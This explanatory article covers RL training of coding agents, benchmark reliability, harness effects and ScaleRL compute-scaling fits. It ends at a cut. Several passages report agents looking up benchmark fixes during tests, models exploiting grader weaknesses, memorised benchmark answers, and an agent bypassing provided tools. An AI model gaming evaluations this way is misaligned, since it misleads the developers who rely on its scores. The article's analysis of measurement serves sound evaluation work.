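# Reinforcement learning compute and coding agents: are the gains continuing?

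## How reinforcement learning trains a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands inside a software project. Given an instruction, such as a bug report, it searches the code, makes a change, runs the tests and reads the output, and continues until it submits its work. Much of the recent training of these agents is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have rapidly increased their spending on RL since 2024. Whether the extra spending will keep producing better agents depends a good deal on when a model can learn from an attempt and how much the attempt costs.

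### Where RL sits in a model's training

Developers train a coding agent in stages, and RL usually comes last. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text and code. Continued pretraining repeats this on a narrower body of text, here mostly code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns by imitation, but from worked examples, such as transcripts of an agent fixing a bug. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the move from SFT to RL as a shift from mimicking expert examples to learning through interaction. That suits software because a test suite can show whether the finished code works, even though nobody can say in advance which sequence of steps is right.

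Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a typical order of training stages in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company took Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on mostly code, added a short round of SFT, and then ran RL on a large set of coding tasks. The model that an RL run begins with is its starting model, which another developer may have already trained with RL.

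SFT can resemble RL when it trains a model on its own successful attempts. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with an open 72-billion-parameter model that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They ran the model ten times on each training task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, mainly to stop it issuing badly formatted commands. This raised the score to 20%, and RL then raised it to 39%. The two gains are not a fair comparison of the methods, because the RL stage ran for many rounds and ended with twice the context length.

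### One training step

RL needs tasks that a computer can grade. Each task is packaged as an environment, which consists of a codebase in an isolated container, an instruction, and a grader that scores the finished attempt. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249. They removed, among others, tasks whose tests gave different results over 50 repeated runs, because scores on those tasks would depend partly on luck.

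At each step, the training software picks a batch of tasks, and the current model produces a group of rollouts for each one. A rollout is one complete attempt, including every tool call and its output. The rollouts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Golubev and colleagues used ten per task. Their grader gave each rollout 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it did not, with a deduction for running past a set number of turns. Cursor also scores how concise the code is and whether it follows good engineering practice.

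The software then subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score to get that rollout's advantage. Suppose two of the model's eight rollouts on a task pass. The average score is 2/8, or 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the passing rollouts, with weight 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, with weight 0.25. If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

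Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent opens the wrong file, misreads an error and wastes ten turns before it finds the bug, but the tests pass at the end, the update reinforces the wasted turns along with the useful ones. Separating them requires comparing a great many rollouts. Long tasks therefore give little information for the amount of text they involve, because a rollout with perhaps a hundred decisions produces only one number.

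The group average comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that it replaces a second network, which the previous standard method trained to predict the expected score. GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for dropping the division because it gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Cursor also leaves it out. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify trivial differences in behaviour. The choice may not matter much, since Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*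 that three versions performed similarly on mathematics problems.

### Why the model has to fail some of the time

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how much a group of pass-or-fail rollouts moves the weights. If *k* of *G* rollouts pass, the update is the average direction that favours the passing rollouts minus the average direction that favours the failing ones, scaled by a multiplier. The standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. The multiplier is σ with GRPO's division by σ, and σ² without it. Both are zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail, and largest at an even split.

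| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier with division (σ) | Multiplier without (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight rollouts, that chance is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are wasted across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates.

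The problem can be worse on software tasks. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model planted bugs in real codebases and another made four attempts to repair each bug. Of the 63 groups of attempts, 47 failed every time, 3 passed every time, and 13 were mixed. Only the mixed groups contributed to the update, so about four fifths of the rollouts added nothing. The sample is small, and with more than four attempts some of the 47 would surely have produced a success. A stronger model repaired 17 of those 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. After brief SFT on the stronger model's repairs, the weaker model went from no successes to mixed results on three of the five bugs that the team retested.

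The obvious remedy is to make more attempts, but a task can need many when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the success rate. This is 3 attempts at a 50% success rate, 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%. If the model never succeeds, as Liu and colleagues point out, RL has no reward to learn from. A widely used recipe (the algorithm, settings and data selection of an RL run) from *DAPO* (2025) discards groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In that work, the number of tasks the model always solved kept growing during training. Golubev and colleagues went further, removing tasks from the second half of their run if the model had never solved them or already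 solved them about two thirds of the time.

RL tasks therefore lose their training value as the model improves. A bug that the model fixes one time in four is excellent training material, but the same bug is worthless once the model fixes it every time. Graders that give more than a pass or fail reduce this problem somewhat, since passing rollouts may still differ in length or quality, but the model then learns only to make its rollouts shorter or tidier.

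### pass@1 and pass@k

The same group of rollouts can yield two scores. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. For one task with success probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice *p* has to be estimated, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that using the observed success rate in its place underestimates pass@k on average. The standard fix is to make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and compute the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* without replacement include at least one success: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while using 25% as *p* in the first formula gives 68%.

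Two agents with the same pass@1 over a whole benchmark can differ in pass@k. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%, while one that has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt has the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9%. RL raises the average score within each group, which is pass@1, so any rise in pass@k has to be measured separately. Golubev and colleagues found that RL raised pass@1 from 20% to 39% and pass@10 from 43% to 58%.

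### Why agent rollouts cost so much

A grader can check a mathematics answer by comparing it with a known one, but a coding agent's rollout needs a working computer. The system has to create a container, load the codebase, run each command the model issues, return the output, run the tests at the end, and then wipe or discard everything so that one attempt cannot affect the next. Cursor gives each rollout its own virtual machine and manages hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. It also saves snapshots of running environments to avoid replaying long rollouts after a crash.

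Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, timed rollout infrastructure separately from the model. A scripted sequence of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest of four kinds of infrastructure and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, that difference adds up to about 5,300 worker-hours. A delay of a tenth of a second per action would alone add 4,167 worker-hours over the same number of rollouts. The team works for Daytona, which sells hosted environments and so has an interest in the result, though readers can check how the totals follow from the timings.

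Those hours don't include the model's own computation, which is also large. Rollouts on long software tasks often take tens or hundreds of turns, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an account of RL at the coding company Cognition. The history grows with every turn, and Golubev and colleagues had to allow for histories of 131,000 tokens. Cognition keeps each rollout on the same group of processors, which can hold the history in memory instead of reprocessing it at each turn.

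Rollouts also finish at very different times. If the training software waits for the slowest one, expensive processors sit idle. Many developers therefore use two pools of processors, one to generate rollouts and one to update weights. They accept that some rollouts will come from a slightly outdated version of the model, a problem known as staleness. The slower pool determines how long a training step takes. Graviet and colleagues cite work in which generating rollouts took more than 90% of the total running time.

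### What "more RL compute" can mean

RL compute is all the computation used in an RL run, both to generate rollouts and to update the weights. It is roughly the product of the number of steps, the tasks per step, the attempts per task, the tokens per rollout, and the compute per token, which grows with the size of the model. A developer can therefore increase RL compute tenfold in quite different ways, such as training for more steps or using a larger model.

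- More steps, so that the weights change more often.
- More attempts per task, which makes mixed groups likelier on hard tasks and steadies the average.
- Longer rollouts. Golubev and colleagues doubled both the context and the permitted number of turns halfway through, to let the agent try harder problems.
- More tasks. Cursor never trains on the same task twice, whereas Khatri and colleagues scaled up by going repeatedly through a set of about 53,000 problems.
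- A larger model, for which every token costs more.

Two runs can use the same amount of compute in very different ways, and developers rarely disclose publicly how they used it. Baronio and colleagues write that Cognition gained access to two orders of magnitude more compute between one model and the next. They mention more environments and more steps but don't break down the compute. Step counts are a poor substitute for a breakdown because they can leave out much of the sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that when a recipe discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, the reported steps are usually only those that changed the weights, and there can be five times as many sampling rounds.

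### Early history

The present interest in scaling RL dates from September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that RL had taught to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published a chart showing that its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with training compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The training run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all, and it raised the score on the same competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. DeepSeek had not applied RL extensively to software engineering, because grading took too long. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released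 o3, with ten times the training compute of o1, and said that it had also used RL to teach the model to use tools. Open work on RL for software agents also appeared during 2025, though the scores from this period are now only of historical interest. SWE-RL avoided the problem of many turns by having the model write a whole patch at once. DeepSWE, SkyRL, and Golubev and colleagues at Nebius trained on full multi-turn rollouts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder learned in 20,000 environments running in parallel.

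### Rising, rising as fast, and worth the cost

People who ask whether RL is "still working" may be asking whether scores are still rising, whether each tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points, or how much compute each additional point takes. Suppose an agent scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours of RL, 50% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. Its scores are still rising, but the first tenfold increase in compute added ten points and the second added six. Each additional point took an average of 900 GPU-hours during the first increase and 15,000 during the second.

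Evidence that scores are rising is often mistaken for evidence of how fast they are rising. OpenAI wrote that a further order of magnitude of compute still brought clear gains for o3, which established that scores were rising but not at what rate. The o1 chart does give information about the rate, but its horizontal axis is logarithmic. A straight line on such an axis (a log-linear trend) means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Each further gain of that size therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before, even though the chart shows no apparent slowdown. The line also can't continue forever, because no agent can score above 100%, which is one reason researchers also fit curves that level off.

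Performance curves alone do not show whether a gain is worth its cost. A developer pays for an RL run once and spreads the cost across all later users, so a company with millions of users can justify a run that a university could not. The same gain in percentage points can also differ in value, since going from 50% to 56% removes about an eighth of an agent's failures, while going from 90% to 96% removes more than half. The developer could also have used the same compute for more pretraining, or for more attempts at each task once the agent is in use, and would need to know the return on those to judge whether the RL run was worthwhile.

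## How labs measure a coding agent's improvement

Developers mainly use four measures of a coding agent's improvement: reward on tasks held out of training, scores on public benchmarks, scores on a company's private benchmarks, and the cost or number of steps per task. These can give very different results for the same model, often for reasons that have little to do with its ability, so whether an agent's scores are still rising depends on which ones a developer looks at.

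### Reward on held-out tasks

The reward is the easiest measure to watch during a training run. Developers set aside some tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, run successive versions of the model on them, and plot the average score against training steps. The curve Cursor published for Composer 2 rose throughout the run. Cursor evaluates each version on a fixed copy of its product's software so that product updates cannot affect the scores.

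Such a curve is good evidence of whether the model is still learning, because the tasks, the grader and the harness (the program that gives the model its tools, instructions and context) stay the same throughout the run. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because held-out reward also rises if the model learns to exploit a weakness in the grader. The reward may also cover more than the finished code. Cursor, for example, rewards good communication and penalizes long rollouts and unfinished to-do lists. Rewards at different companies are not comparable, so developers turn to benchmarks.

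### Benchmarks made from old bug fixes

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for measuring coding agents. It pairs resolved bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that settled them. The agent receives the text of the report and the codebase as it stood before the fix. Its code must then pass every test in a set it hasn't seen, which includes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, along with regression tests that should pass on both. Many of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

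OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that depended on details missing from the problem description. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that cannot guess or remember the missing details can in practice score at most about 84%.

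Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, is likely when both are on the public internet. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests needed a parameter that the task description did not require, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three reproduced details of the original fix or description for some tasks. A higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers.

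Even code that passes a benchmark's tests without cheating may not be good work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project, as they would review any contribution. They would not have merged many of the PRs that passed the benchmark's tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

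OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, some public and some private, which the data company Scale AI built from the histories of 41 projects. Most published scores use the 731 public tasks, which cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score on these rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the public tasks too, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests too limited to catch an incomplete fix.

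If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent scoring 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of those passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude, found such tests to be the most common fault. It also found a task whose tests require a bug. They pass only if an operator meaning "is not one of" returns false for a number that is not in the list, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

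SWE-bench Multilingual, from the SWE-bench team, applies the same method to 300 tasks in nine programming languages. It also draws on public code histories, so it can have the same kinds of faults.

### Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE

Terminal-Bench began as a project of Stanford researchers and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit. The agent gets a task to complete from a command line, and hidden checks inspect the result. The tasks vary widely, and Cursor objects that many are puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that software engineers rarely meet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the agent has to rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it gives the same answers at least 5,000 times as fast. The task is difficult, but the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants, because the instructions list the edge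 cases that the hidden checks cover and the features that the agent can leave out.

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve (not the 2025 model of the same name), contains 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there was no public fix for a model to memorise. Hand-written programs check what the finished software does, regardless of how its functions are named. Datacurve says the reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for the changes in SWE-bench Pro. It also audited SWE-bench Pro's graders and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, though it has an interest in promoting its own competing benchmark.

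DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so a few results can noticeably change the score. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* describes a downloadable package that includes the reference solutions, which could end up in later training data.

### CursorBench and FrontierCode

Cursor and Cognition each built a private benchmark because they thought public ones were too unlike their customers' work. Cursor takes the tasks in CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task involves 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The instructions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. In one task, the user reports that an operation failed after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded, points to some code and asks for a fix. The agent has to search the production logs, ignore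 unrelated warnings and discover that a build tool has mistranslated a line of code. Besides correctness, Cursor measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves towards the user.

Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading criteria consist of blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and lesser points of quality. An agent that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted share of the criteria it meets. In some unusual checks, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original broken code, where they should fail, and can limit how many files the agent changes. A language model also adapts the reference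 tests to the names the agent chose.

Some blockers are matters of taste. One task requires the agent to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is identical, but a later change to the function could separate the lines. The maintainer had made this a blocker, though plenty of competent engineers would have accepted the code.

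Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, with 43% more blocking criteria and larger tasks. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

The table gives the highest scores for each benchmark. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) announce Cognition's own models and also list competitors' results. The FrontierCode score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most of the other scores predate the models of late 2026.

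| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | – | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% | – | OpenAI, 2026 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.4% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Pan and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | Cognition, September 2026 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | GPT-6 Astra | Cognition, September 2026 |
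| CursorBench 3.1 | 72.9% | Claude Fable 5 | Cursor, 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 |

### How a score moves when the model stays the same

The choice of harness alone can change a model's score by several points. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a bare command-line harness, and published the results in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost exactly what Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 therefore leads Claude Opus 4.5 by about six points on the companies' own figures but trails it by about one in the common harness. A common harness can still favor some models, since a developer may have trained its model to work with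 particular tools. Harbor, which distributes DeepSWE, notes that the benchmark's leaderboard uses one harness for every model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists several harnesses for the FrontierCode benchmark, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's Devin.

The measured gain from training can depend heavily on the harness. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness. Kimi K2.5, the open model from which Cursor built it, scored 65.1% in the same harness, but its developer had reported 73.0%. Cursor's training therefore added either 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the baseline. The 8.6-point gain is the fairer comparison because both models used the same harness, although some of it may come from Composer 2 having learned to use Cursor's tools.

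Agents can also look up the answer during the test. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted access to the command line could search a project's history for the fix or download the repaired code. It then hid the history and blocked GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. CAIS warned that these measures might not stop more capable models. FrontierCode 1.1 allows legitimate internet use but gives a score of zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution.

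Baronio and colleagues described the checks behind Cognition's SWE-bench Pro scores for its model SWE-1.6. They read hundreds of rollouts and found missing software dependencies, time limits that worked differently between harnesses, errors in collecting the agents' code changes, and graders that ran out of memory. Faults like these can make a correct solution fail, so fixing them may raise a score without further training. The team also confirmed that no project appeared in both its training tasks and the benchmark. It tried to reproduce OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.3-Codex in three harnesses, and its best score, 54.0%, fell slightly short.

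Most models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. In Cursor's results for CursorBench 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.3% at low effort and 64.8% at the maximum, for about six times the cost per task. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored six points higher at low effort and one point lower at the maximum. A chart of successive releases, each at its best setting, would therefore show a small decline even though the newer model clearly improved at low effort.

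Revising a benchmark also changes its scores. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench 3 but 52.2% on version 3.1, for which Cursor had added problems in planning, code review and bug-finding and revised some of the grading. Cognition published scores for eight models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third place to sixth. Kimi K3, the model on which Cognition had trained SWE-2, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so SWE-2's lead over its starting model stayed at about six points. A benchmark can therefore mislead readers about how good a model is even when it supports the claim that training improved it.

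### Why a point is not always worth the same

Percentage points near the bottom or top of a benchmark are not comparable with points in the middle. In the simplest form of the Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, an agent's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)), where θ is the agent's ability and z is the task's difficulty. This curve is S-shaped, so the same gain in ability adds fewer percentage points near either end than in the middle. If ability rises by 1, the chance of success goes from 50% to 73% on a medium-difficulty task, from 90% to 96% on an easy one, and from 5% to about 13% on a hard one.

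The Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page reports a version of this model fitted to 36,289 pass-or-fail results from 68 agents. On results not used in the fitting, the model did well, ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time. A benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties, so its overall curve will be flatter than the curve for a single task.

Cognition's figures for two versions of Terminal-Bench show the effect. Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 scored 91.4% and 88.3% on version 2.1, a gap of three points. On version 4 they scored 55.8% and 21.5%, a gap of 34 points. The older tasks had become too easy to separate the two models. Broken tasks further limit how much scores on a benchmark can rise.

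Benchmark scores can make it hard to tell whether RL has diminishing returns. A model whose ability grows steadily will gain points slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few unsolved tasks remain. Someone who looks only at the final slowdown could conclude that RL had stopped working, when the benchmark was too easy for the model. The safest comparisons use the same benchmark throughout and avoid scores near the bottom or top of its range.

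Small differences in scores may also be noise. With one attempt at each of 100 independent tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is five percentage points. Repeating the attempts reduces the effect of chance within each task, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Cursor warns that small differences on CursorBench may not be statistically meaningful.

### Why a company's own benchmark needs outside confirmation

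Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, close to the 63.8% of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. On FrontierCode 1.1, Pan and colleagues at Cognition reported 25.6% for Composer 2.5 and 46.5% for Opus 4.8. Composer 2.5 was also 13 points behind on SWE-bench Multilingual.

This could have happened without either company cheating. Cursor trains its models in its own harness, on tasks that resemble its customers' sessions, and then tests them on similar tasks. The resulting gains may be real for people who use Cursor but carry over poorly to other work. However, Cognition competes with Cursor, and its benchmark is no more independent. Five contractors whom Baronio and colleagues thanked for work on training data and tools are also listed as outside contributors to FrontierCode. A model could learn these people's ideas of good code in training and be rewarded for them on the benchmark,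 even if no test tasks leaked into training. To its credit, Cognition published the version 2.0 results that moved its own model down the ranking.

Keeping the tasks private protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them, and close inspection exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes leakage checks, a list of any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. A company could supply much of that without releasing every task. Until it does, a gain on its own benchmark is more convincing when the new model also outscores its starting model on a test that someone else runs.

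### Cost, steps and what pass rates miss

Two agents can reach the same score with very different amounts of work. Companies usually calculate a task's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the agent used by the model's published price per token. On CursorBench 3.1, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort cost $7.59 per task, about 14 times as much as Composer 2.5 at $0.55, but it used only five times as many tokens and 1.6 times as many steps. Much of the difference in cost therefore comes from the price per token, which depends on the model's size and what its owner chooses to charge. Cursor relies on prices because it cannot see how much computation its competitors use. Within one company's series of models, tokens and steps are a better guide to whether training has made the agent more efficient.

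A pass rate also doesn't measure what the agent is like to work with, which Cognition calls "model UX" (user experience). The preview of SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher on SWE-bench Pro than its predecessor after far more RL, but Baronio and colleagues found it tiresome in their own daily use. It overthought problems, checked its work excessively and took too many turns. It had also learned to search code with commands it wrote itself instead of the provided tools, because they were more flexible and solved tasks faster. Users had to approve each command, sometimes every 10 to 20 seconds, and found it harder to follow what the agent was doing. The team attributed several of these habits to large-scale RL. It didn't report how often they occurred, so its account is best treated as anecdotal evidence from experienced users.

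Cognition then trained the final SWE-1.6 again from the original pretrained model, with a penalty for unnecessarily long rollouts. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* (2026) that the number of turns stayed flat during training, while the share of tasks solved remained similar to that of a run without the penalty. The finished model looped less, ran more of its tool calls in parallel and relied less on the command line. It scored about the same as the preview on SWE-bench Pro.

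## Experiments that fit performance against RL compute

The cleanest evidence on diminishing returns comes from experiments in which researchers train one model on one set of problems and regularly test it on held-out problems of the same kind. They then fit a curve to score against compute to estimate how fast the score is rising and where it will level off. Almost all of these experiments use math problems that the model answers in a single turn, so they provide only indirect evidence about coding agents.

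### The ScaleRL experiments

The largest of these studies, which Khatri and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its main product was a recipe called ScaleRL. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, except for 1,000 that the team set aside for validation. Every 100 steps, the model answered each validation problem 16 times, and the average pass rate became one point on the curve. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the weights. Each step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 rollouts.

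The team first tested design choices one at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then did runs of 16,000 GPU-hours that each undid one choice. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its weights for each token), for about 50,000.

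### The saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, here in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute if the model, data and recipe stayed the same.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
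- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

Take an illustrative case, with made-up values, in which R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.61, B is 1 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.237 | – |
| 4,000 | 0.405 | +0.168 |
| 40,000 | 0.573 | +0.168 |
| 400,000 | 0.606 | +0.033 |

The first three scores fall exactly on a line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A developer who stopped at 40,000 hours and extended the line would expect a score of 0.741 at 400,000 hours, well above the ceiling. Log-linear gains therefore don't rule out that scores will soon level off.

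How long such a stretch lasts depends on B. Going from one eleventh of the total gain to ten elevenths takes a 100^(1/B)-fold increase in compute, which is a hundredfold when B is 1 and tenfold when B is 2. In the larger ScaleRL runs on mathematics, B ranged from 1.65 to 2.44, so most of the improvement came within a 7- to 16-fold increase. The slope of the straight part isn't enough to determine the ceiling, because at the midpoint it is proportional to B × (A − R₀). A run approaching a low ceiling quickly can therefore look the same as one approaching a high ceiling slowly.

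### How well early fits predicted longer training

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 hours of the 100,000-hour run, and the later scores followed it closely towards an estimated ceiling of 0.645. They left out the first 1,500 hours because the score rises almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the problems before settling into the S shape. Including those hours barely changed the result.

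The prediction was easier than it sounds, because the run had already made most of its gain by 50,000 hours. With the fitted values (B of 1.70 and C_mid of 10,909 hours), the formula gives 93% of the eventual gain by that point and 98% by 100,000 hours. The second half of the compute therefore added less than 5% of the total gain, or about three points of pass rate at most. For the Scout run, where the team fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000, the same calculation gives a rise from 90% to 98%. These tests are good evidence that the runs leveled off, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the ceiling while the score was still climbing fast.

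The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve. Researchers who study pretraining usually fit a power law, which here would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When the team fitted a power law to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the power law agreed only when the team fitted it to scores from late in the run. The S-shaped curve's consistency is a good reason to prefer it for this run, but two sensible researchers with the same early data could have reached very different conclusions about how much the score could still improve.

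RL runs also vary by chance. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and the team treated differences smaller than 0.02 as noise.

### What raised the ceiling

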